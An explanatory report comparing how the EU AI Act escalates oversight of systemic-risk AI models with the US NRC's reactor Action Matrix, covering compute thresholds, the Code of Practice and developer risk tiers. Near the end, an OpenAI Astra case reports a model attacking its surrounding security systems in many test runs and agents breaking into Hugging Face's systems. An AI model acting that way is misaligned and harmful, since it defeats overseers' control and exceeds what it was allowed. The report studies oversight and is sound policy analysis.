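# How the EU AI Act escalates oversight of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

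## The EU rules and the nuclear inspection system they are compared with

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state, without the need for national legislation. Most of its text covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants, and it classifies these by how they are used. A shorter part covers models, the large trained networks on which many different products run. Developers of these models answer to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, rather than to national authorities.

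For the most capable models, the European Commission has a range of options, from asking questions to fining the developer. How it moves from one to the next is less clear, particularly whether any measurement obliges it to act. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a well-documented example of a regulator that settled this in advance. Since 2000, it has used a published table that matches each nuclear plant's results to the NRC's response.

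### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently do many distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The definition excludes models that a developer is still using for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Whether a model is covered therefore depends partly on what it can do and partly on whether a company has made it available in the EU.

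The Act gives no figure for "significant generality", but the European Commission later added one in guidelines. According to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

Some of these models also carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which the Act ties to the abilities of the most advanced ones. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value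 chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it. Article 3(65) does not distinguish mild systemic risks from grave ones. In practice the Commission classifies models rather than risks, with a presumption based mainly on the amount of computation used in training.

The AI Act sets two layers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. The first, in Article 53, applies to every provider, meaning every company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must draw up technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

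Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission that they have such a model. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, they must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether these stem from development, release or use. They must also track serious incidents, report them without undue delay along with possible corrective measures, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

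Each of these duties requires the provider to carry out an activity. Article 55 sets no score that a model must reach or stay under, and it describes what it requires in words such as "adequate" and "state of the art". Any thresholds therefore have to come from elsewhere. For now the main candidate is the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 drafted by independent experts. Its Safety and Security Chapter deals with systemic risk. A provider may rely on the Code to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request). A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. The Act's confidentiality rules cover everything a provider hands over under Article 55, including trade secrets.

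### Who decides, and from what date

The Commission takes the formal decisions, and its AI Office supervises the models from day to day. The Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal standing. The EU AI Act treats references to the AI Office as references to the Commission, so a company in dispute with the Office is in dispute with the Commission.

Two other bodies advise but cannot order a provider to do anything. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and helps coordinate how the Act works across the EU. The scientific panel is a group of independent experts whom the Commission selects. It supports the AI Office in its supervision and can send it a qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a particular model.

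The rules for general-purpose models took effect in stages:

- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- 2 August 2025: the duties begin to apply to models that providers place on the market from this date.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains its powers to investigate and enforce.
- 2 August 2027: the duties reach models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law usually called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, found that the Omnibus does not affect the August 2026 step. The firm still gave August 2027 as the general deadline for older models after the Omnibus was adopted.

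Because the rules took effect in stages, providers had legal duties for a year that the Commission could not enforce. A model released in July 2025 may also stay outside the rules until August 2027, while its successor from the same company is already under them. Developers replace their models quickly, so this gap probably matters less than the year without enforcement.

### How the NRC measures a reactor

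The NRC supervises working power reactors through its Reactor Oversight Process. The process divides safety into seven areas, called cornerstones: initiating events (the mishaps that can start an accident), mitigating systems, barrier integrity, emergency preparedness, radiation safety for workers, radiation safety for the public, and security. The NRC gets information on each area from the plant's own figures and from inspectors.

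The figures are performance indicators, which the NRC defines as quantitative measures of individual attributes of a plant's performance, set against established thresholds. The NRC's summary table lists 17 of them. Plants submit the data about 21 days after each quarter ends, and inspectors check the submissions. Each result gets a colour, from green through white and yellow to red.

One of the simplest indicators counts unplanned scrams. A scram is a rapid shutdown of the reactor, which either an operator or an automatic system can set off. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula:

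value = (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000) ÷ (hours critical in the last four quarters)

A reactor is "critical" when it is sustaining a chain reaction, and the count includes only scrams that interrupt that reaction. The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at 80 per cent of capacity. A value above 3.0 is white, above 6.0 yellow and above 25.0 red.

Dividing by running time can change a plant's rating. Three scrams in 8,000 critical hours give a value of about 2.6, which is green, while three in 6,000 hours give 3.5, which is white. In a similar case, the trade publication GlobalSpec reported that the NRC moved the Callaway plant in Missouri into a closer category of supervision in early 2021, after three unplanned scrams in a year with fewer critical hours than normal. To reach red, a reactor would have to scram about once every twelve days of running.

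The NRC set the line between green and white by looking at the worst value each plant had recorded and choosing a round figure that left about 95 per cent of plants in the green. A white rating is therefore a sign that a plant's result is unusual for the industry, but little evidence of danger. The two higher lines come from probabilistic risk assessment, which models how combinations of failures could damage a reactor core. Analysts raised the scram rate in the models and measured how much the estimated frequency of core damage increased. Yellow begins where that frequency rises by one in 100,000 per reactor per year, and red where it rises by one in 10,000.

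Many indicators lack this kind of backing. The thresholds for coolant leakage are 50 and 100 per cent of the limit in the plant's technical specifications. For the share of key emergency staff who have recently taken part in a drill, the NRC had no past data, so a group of experts from the agency and the industry agreed on 80 and 60 per cent. Several indicators have no red band, because nobody could tie them to a level of risk that would justify one. The NRC often set thresholds without being able to calculate a core damage frequency for them, which is relevant to the objection that no one can calculate the equivalent for AI.

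Before adopting the indicators, NRC staff tested them on 17 reactors that the agency's senior managers had already assessed. The indicators generally separated the poor plants from the superior ones but did worse with plants in the middle of the range. Some of the poor plants had design faults that no indicator covered.

Some in the industry also argued that counting manual scrams could make an operator hesitate to shut down a reactor when necessary. The NRC tested a replacement measure for six months, concluded that it would probably miss some scrams, and kept the original. The NRC publishes the thresholds alongside plants' results on its *Quarterly Performance Indicators* pages, except for security, where it withholds the details.

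### How inspectors' findings get a colour

Inspectors look for problems that the indicators miss. Each site has at least two resident inspectors, and teams from the regional offices also visit. When inspectors find that a plant has fallen short, the NRC uses its significance determination process to rate how much the problem matters for safety or security. The rating is green for very low significance, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. The plant can appeal, but the finding counts in the meantime.

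Most findings are green. *Seabrook Station* (Dentel, 2026), a typical report, lists three findings for a New Hampshire reactor in the third quarter of 2026, all of them green and all violations of NRC requirements. Findings above green are rare. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) counts 84 of them nationwide from 2015 to 2024. About 65 per cent of those came to light through a failure or through follow-up work, such as inspections after an event and reviews of plants' own reports. The other 35 per cent came from NRC inspections in security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety.

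Because findings and indicators use the same four colours, the NRC can count them together. If one problem produces both a white indicator and a white finding, the NRC generally counts it only once.

### From colours to a response

The Action Matrix is the table the NRC uses to decide what action to take based on the colours. The current version is in the agency's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), an inspection manual chapter dated 14 May 2026. Here, "inputs" means both indicator results and inspection findings.

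| Column | What puts a plant there | Inspection | Further response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | All inputs green, apart from white findings that the plant identified itself | Routine ("baseline") programme | None; the plant corrects its own problems |
| 2. Regulatory Response | One or more other white inputs | Baseline plus a supplemental inspection | A branch chief or division director meets the plant's operator |
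| 3. Degraded Performance | One yellow input | Baseline plus a broader supplemental inspection | The regional administrator meets senior management |
| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Several yellow inputs, or one red | Baseline plus the most extensive supplemental inspection, including safety culture | A letter recording the operator's commitments; possible orders, up to shutdown; a meeting with the NRC's commissioners |
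| 5. Unacceptable Performance | A judgement that the NRC lacks reasonable assurance of safe operation | Assessment of safety culture | A shutdown order |

The counting is mechanical. Suppose a plant has one yellow finding, fixes the problem, and passes the inspection that closes the finding. Months later, the NRC rates a second finding yellow, and this one dates from the quarter when the first was still open. The plant goes to Column 4 because it had two yellow inputs at once for part of that quarter.

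The sanctions are much less automatic. In Column 4, only the letter of commitments is mandatory, and the NRC only has to consider issuing demands for information and orders. No number of colours automatically puts a plant in Column 5. The agency has to conclude that it has lost confidence in the operator, for instance after repeated serious violations, and the shutdown order follows from that conclusion. The matrix therefore fixes in advance how intensively the NRC will inspect and how senior an official it will send, but not when a reactor has to shut down.

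The NRC can also respond more or less strongly than the matrix prescribes when the prescribed response would be inappropriate, though the plant stays in the same column. The regional office must write a memorandum giving the prescribed response, its proposed alternative, and its reasons. The agency's executive director for operations must approve the request and inform the commissioners, and the NRC then publishes the memorandum.

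A plant needs more than an improved indicator to return to Column 1. If an indicator turns white in the second quarter and green again in the third, the NRC opens a white finding in its place, which keeps the plant in Column 2 until the supplemental inspection is complete. If inspectors are satisfied in the fourth quarter, the plant returns to Column 1 as of their closing meeting. Otherwise, the finding stays open and they come back. Inspection findings had to count for at least four quarters until the NRC dropped that minimum in 2023. Column 4 is harder to leave. A plant can do so only after meeting the criteria in its letter of commitments, and the NRC may continue some of the extra attention for up to two years afterwards.

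In its assessments for 2025, the NRC (2026) placed 90 of 95 reactors in Column 1, five in Column 2, and none in Columns 3 to 5.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The matrix above is more lenient than the one the NRC used until this year. Under the earlier rule, three white inputs in the same performance area were enough to move a plant to Column 3. In June 2025 Gavrilas, then the agency's executive director for operations, proposed on behalf of the staff that white inputs should no longer add up in this way. The staff also proposed that white findings a plant identifies itself should stop counting in the matrix, though inspectors would still follow them up. The proposal came after Congress told the NRC in 2024 to make its oversight more efficient and President Trump ordered it in May 2025 to revise the Reactor Oversight Process and "reduce unnecessary burdens".

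*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) recorded the commissioners' approval of both changes on 26 January. The changes entered the manual on 14 May, according to a change notice (NRC, 2026).

The staff's main evidence was that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated white inputs since 2015. This suggests the change will affect the column of few plants. It is weaker evidence that the old rule had no effect, because operators with two white inputs had good reason to avoid a third, and the record would look the same if the rule had worked as a deterrent. The argument for leaving out self-identified findings seems stronger. Operators who looked for faults in their own plants used to risk a worse column if they found one, and the staff estimated that about 20 per cent of white findings in the previous decade would have qualified for this exclusion.

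The commissioners also voted on 25 March 2026 to shrink the baseline inspection programme. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, this change, efficiencies from 2025 and further proposals on security would together cut baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent, which the NRC justifies by the industry's improved record. The engineering team inspection, for example, will take place every three years instead of every year. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) requires the staff to assess the cumulative effect of the changes later, and allows them to adjust the programme again if safety performance declines significantly. A September letter to the NRC's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated the combined effect of all its reforms.

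The NRC has kept the scram indicator so far. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argues that the NRC should abolish a related indicator for scrams with complications. It complains in part that half of all formal queries about indicators since 2022 concerned the meaning of that one. The argument relies on keeping the 7,000-hour indicator, which already counts every unplanned scram.

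### Five features for the comparison

This kind of oversight, which can be called indicator-triggered escalation, tightens under a preset rule when a measured result crosses a threshold and relaxes when performance recovers. The reactor system has five features to look for in the EU rules.

1. Regular indicators. The company reports the same quantities at fixed intervals, including when nothing has gone wrong.
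2. Published thresholds. The numbers at which concern begins are public before the results come in, and no company sets its own.
3. A rating of significance. The regulator grades the problems it finds on a common scale, so that a serious one counts for more than a trivial one.
4. A response fixed in advance. A given rating commits the regulator to a minimum step, and it has to give reasons if it does something else. Reactors meet this test for inspections and meetings, but not for shutdown, and it would be unfair to ask more of the EU.
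5. A rule for returning to normal. The company knows what it must show for the extra oversight to end.

A regime can have some of these without the others. If a regulator publishes a threshold without attaching a fixed response to it, a company can still see at what point the regulator becomes concerned. A rating of significance is useful even if the regulator has no regular data to go with it.

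## How a model comes under the systemic-risk duties

The AI Act sets a threshold for training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. This threshold is the one published number in the Act that can change a provider's legal duties without a decision by the Commission.

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Capabilities are supposed to be assessed with benchmarks and other technical tools, which the Commission can specify in later legislation. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

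Although the Act only "presumes" that a model above the compute threshold belongs in the class, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the threshold will matter more than that wording suggests, because it provides an actual cutoff. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) support this. Under the guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission of a model only if it passes the compute threshold or results from a large modification of a model already in the class.

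### Estimating training compute

The threshold counts the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), not the number per second. For many large language models, the guidelines give this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust that parameter.

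Suppose two developers each train a model on 15 trillion tokens. One model has 120 billion parameters, so its training compute is 6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The other has 100 billion parameters, and its training compute is 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold.

Providers can also estimate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. With the values the guidelines use for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three weeks.

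The European Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. For the smaller model above, that margin runs from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, so an honest estimate can fall on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ threshold.

Providers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data they discard. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model generates 6 trillion tokens of synthetic text and its provider trains it further on the best tenth. Generating the text adds about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the extra training adds 0.36 × 10²⁴, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵ and puts the model over the threshold.

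When counting training compute, providers can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and publicly accessible synthetic data. They can also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. This exclusion is probably the most important, since distillation can pass on much of a large model's ability at a fraction of the compute. Computation used to answer questions does not count as training either, although reasoning models rely on it heavily. The research group Epoch AI judged OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini likely to be under the threshold.

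These counting rules are not binding on providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Notification and objections

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the training-compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers reserve their chips well in advance, the Commission's guidelines say they should estimate the total compute before the main training run starts, and notify at that point if the estimate meets the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life. The notification includes the estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of the method.

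The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before its release. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory has to confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

When a provider notifies the European Commission, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The most obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the Commission expects the provider to support with actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission's standard for "most advanced" changes over time, so a score that would have put a model in that class in 2024 may not do so in 2026. A provider can also concede that its model is highly capable but argue that it still presents no systemic risk. It cannot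 rely on safeguards to show this, because the Commission considers the risk to be present even when safeguards control it.

Under the Commission's reading, a provider that objects to classification has to prove its case. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues instead that high-impact capabilities are necessary, but that a model must also meet the separate definition of systemic risk before it belongs in the class. The right to object under Article 52 gives this argument some support, since that right would make little sense if capability settled the matter. But under Article 51, a model that meets either of the article's conditions "shall be classified" as having systemic risk. In practice, the two readings differ mostly in who has to prove what, and the Commission's is much easier to administer.

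The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments and gives its reasons. Before rejecting them, it must show the provider a draft decision and hear its response. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps, and the duties continue to apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end as soon as the provider is told, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

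### Companies that modify someone else's model

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is presumed to be one too, and the company must itself notify the Commission. If the company can neither find nor estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

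The one-third mark is a high bar. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it and still fall short. That much compute would be more than enough to put a new model over the threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as forward-looking. The mark is also only indicative. The underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, and compute is a poor guide to that because fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can take little compute.

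### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also place a model in the class by decision. It can do so when a provider has failed to notify, in which case the duties run from the date the model met the condition. It can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. For this it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the list, which begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute used. The remaining criteria are:

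- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools;
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

The law also sets a threshold of 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but reaching it does not by itself classify a model as having systemic risk. It settles only one of the criteria that the European Commission weighs together, and there is no formula for combining them. In its answers on AI agents, the Commission has indicated that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

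*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, even though its training took about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The paper's reasons are that ESM3 is state of the art and has unusual inputs and outputs, and Annex XIII leaves room for designation on these grounds. It is harder to show that ESM3 is general-purpose at all, because under its guidelines the Commission normally looks for models that generate language, images or video and excludes those that perform only a narrow set of tasks.

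A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation based on Annex XIII after six months, if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives no equivalent right to a provider whose model passed the compute threshold. That provider can object when it notifies the Commission, but has no stated way to argue later that newer models have overtaken its own. This is odd, given that the class is meant to contain only the most advanced models.

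### What the threshold measures

Training compute is an input to a model, whereas a reactor's scram rate is a result of how the plant runs. If two companies trained models with the same compute, Article 51 would apply to both in the same way, even if one tested its model for months and the other released it untested. The compute threshold is therefore closer to the rule that determines which plants the NRC inspects than to a white or yellow result.

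The Act has only one compute threshold for systemic risk, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP comes under the same Article 55 duties as one trained with forty times as much. The Code lets signatories adjust the depth of their work to the risk, using capability tiers that they define themselves.

Compute is useful for screening models because a developer can estimate it before training, when no benchmark results exist, and because it is harder to dispute than a judgement about danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that compute may be most useful as an initial filter for finding models that need closer evaluation, because better data and model design can raise capability without more compute. The Act goes further by imposing the full duties as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold.

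### How many models pass the threshold

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described systemic-risk models as the work of "a handful of companies". In a statement published with the Code in July 2025 and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers. But they warned that the threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

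They proposed four remedies: updating the threshold, creating a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, exploring thresholds based on capability or other factors, and announcing that enforcement will cover only risks specific to the frontier.

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 more that it could not rule out. Its list runs only to mid-2025, so the number today is almost certainly higher. The count is also imprecise because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI inferred some figures from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

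The chairs' figure was for providers, however, and the 33 models come from only 12 developers, some of which may not sell in the EU. By that count, the chairs' assumption still held in mid-2025. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

Raising the threshold tenfold would limit the number of models covered for a time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but over 200 by 2030. A higher threshold could also miss important models. Of the 33 models, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs named as examples of the most advanced models, had no numerical estimate.

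Much of the disagreement over the threshold is about which models the class is meant to cover. The threshold has to keep rising if the class is meant for whichever models are the most advanced at the time. There is a case for keeping it at 10²⁵ FLOP if the class is meant for models capable of serious harm, because better algorithms make a model trained with that much compute more capable each year. The Act's definition favours the first view, so a fixed threshold will fit it less well over time.

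Governments have pressed for a change to the threshold since before the duties applied. In January 2025, France asked for an update by that August, according to Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, published by the regulatory news service MLex. By July, Germany had joined France in wanting a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law.

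The Commission has been slow to update the compute threshold. It made a review of the threshold one of its 2026 priorities but set aside the criteria for designating models, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal Commission document. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The July 2026 amendments to the Act left the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

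## Risk tiers and trigger points that developers set themselves

The Code of Practice contains the EU's nearest equivalent to thresholds that trigger a set response. Unlike nuclear operators, signatories define their own capability levels in advance. They test their models against these levels and commit to holding a model back if its risk is unacceptable.

### What signing the Code does

Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and the Commission assesses any other proof of compliance that a non-signatory offers. Under Article 56 of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice*, the AI Office and the AI Board assess whether a code covers the legal duties and publish their conclusion. The Commission issued a favourable opinion on the code on 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The duties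 began to apply the next day.

The main benefit of signing is predictability. The European Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. The legal protection this gives them is less clear. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. But Article 55(2) uses that phrase only for harmonised standards, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The law firm's reading fits the text better, although the Commission would find it awkward to penalise a company for doing what it had endorsed.

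According to the European Commission, the Code also creates no legal obligations of its own. A signatory that ignores one of the Code's measures loses its easiest way to show compliance, but the Commission would still have to find that the signatory had infringed the Act.

This could change if the Commission used its power to give a code "general validity" through an implementing act. The Act does not define the term. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis from early 2025, when the Code was still a draft, argues that general validity could make the Code enforceable against companies that never signed it. In July 2026 the Commission still described the Code as voluntary.

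### When a signatory has to test

Each signatory to the Code writes a Framework, a company-wide document on how it assesses and limits systemic risk. Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to set out trigger points, at which the company will run extra, lighter evaluations of a model. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a trigger point can depend on time, training compute, development stage, who has access to the model, how much compute it uses to answer, or the tools it can use. For example, a company might run automated tests each time training compute doubles, and again before it connects the model to the internet.

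These lighter evaluations do not have to meet the Code's quality standards for full evaluations. Under Measure 1.2, the signatory considers the results together with what it learns from monitoring released models and from serious incidents. It then widens or deepens its assessment, or starts the full process. Trigger points determine when the company runs the lighter evaluations, but the Code does not specify which result should lead to which step.

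The signatory must complete the full process at least once before it places the model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and begins again. Whatever else a company identifies, Appendix 1.4 requires it to assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
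- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

### Risk tiers and the duty not to proceed

For each of these four risks, Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers may also take into account the model's propensities (what it tends to do) or estimates of risk. The model must not yet have reached the highest tier. For other systemic risks, a signatory can use different criteria if tiers do not suit the risk.

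Signatories must describe in their Framework, in general terms, which safeguards each tier will require. They must also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Signatories give the AI Office the unredacted Framework within five business days of approving it internally, so the Office could learn from these forecasts about an expected new level of capability well before any model has it.

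Reaching a tier does not by itself make a model's risk unacceptable. The signatory must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether risk is acceptable, and why this keeps both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because a model can improve after the test, testers can fail to draw out all its capabilities, and users can get around safeguards.

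The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". Suppose a company sets a tier at 60 successes on 100 hacking tasks, and knows that better tools have typically added 15 successes after release. It might then treat a score of 45 as reaching the tier. A second company with the same tier could choose a margin of five, and the Code gives no figure for deciding which margin is right.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory will continue to develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, it must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary". It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

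On paper this goes further than the NRC's Action Matrix, in which no combination of colours automatically shuts down a reactor. But the duty to stop applies only if the company that wants to release the model finds the risk unacceptable. The Commission has a separate power to order the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

### An example: OpenAI's cyber tiers and Astra

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code. It has three tiers for cyber offence:

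- Tier 1: the model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack.
- Tier 2: the model removes bottlenecks that stop small organisations from scaling up their attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.
- Tier 3: with tools and without human help, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also reaches this tier if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad instruction.

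OpenAI's tier descriptions contain no test scores. OpenAI first runs automated tests, for which it sets in advance the level of performance that suggests a model may have reached a tier. It then gathers further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all this evidence.

In August 2026 OpenAI applied a threshold of this kind to Astra, a model it was preparing for release. In its announcements, OpenAI refers to the "Critical" level in its older Preparedness Framework, which it still calls the foundation of its approach to severe risks (OpenAI, 2026). Critical and Tier 3 have almost the same definition, word for word, so the case shows fairly well how the EU tier would work.

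On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level. It tightened security as though the model had, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. These steps put the safety margin into practice, because OpenAI took them before it had proof.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, based on several tests described in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on this version,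 and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

By then OpenAI had added safeguards. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model on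 3 September, 27 days after first treating the threshold as possibly reached.

This is broadly how the Code is meant to work. OpenAI had published the threshold beforehand, and crossing it delayed the model and changed the terms of its release. The threshold explains only part of the delay, because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

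The planned response was much less developed than the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch's critique of the 2025 revision, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the first Astra announcement, said the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to tailoring safety mitigations to the model, but it does not assign them to particular tiers either. There is also no public pass mark for the safeguards, so an outsider cannot tell whether refusing 91.5 per cent of those requests was comfortably or barely enough.

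Astra also seems to have reached Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in OpenAI's May framework. Measure 4.1 calls for at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would have to define a fourth tier to comply with the Code.

### The same risk, different tiers

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) divides the same risks differently. It sets critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm.

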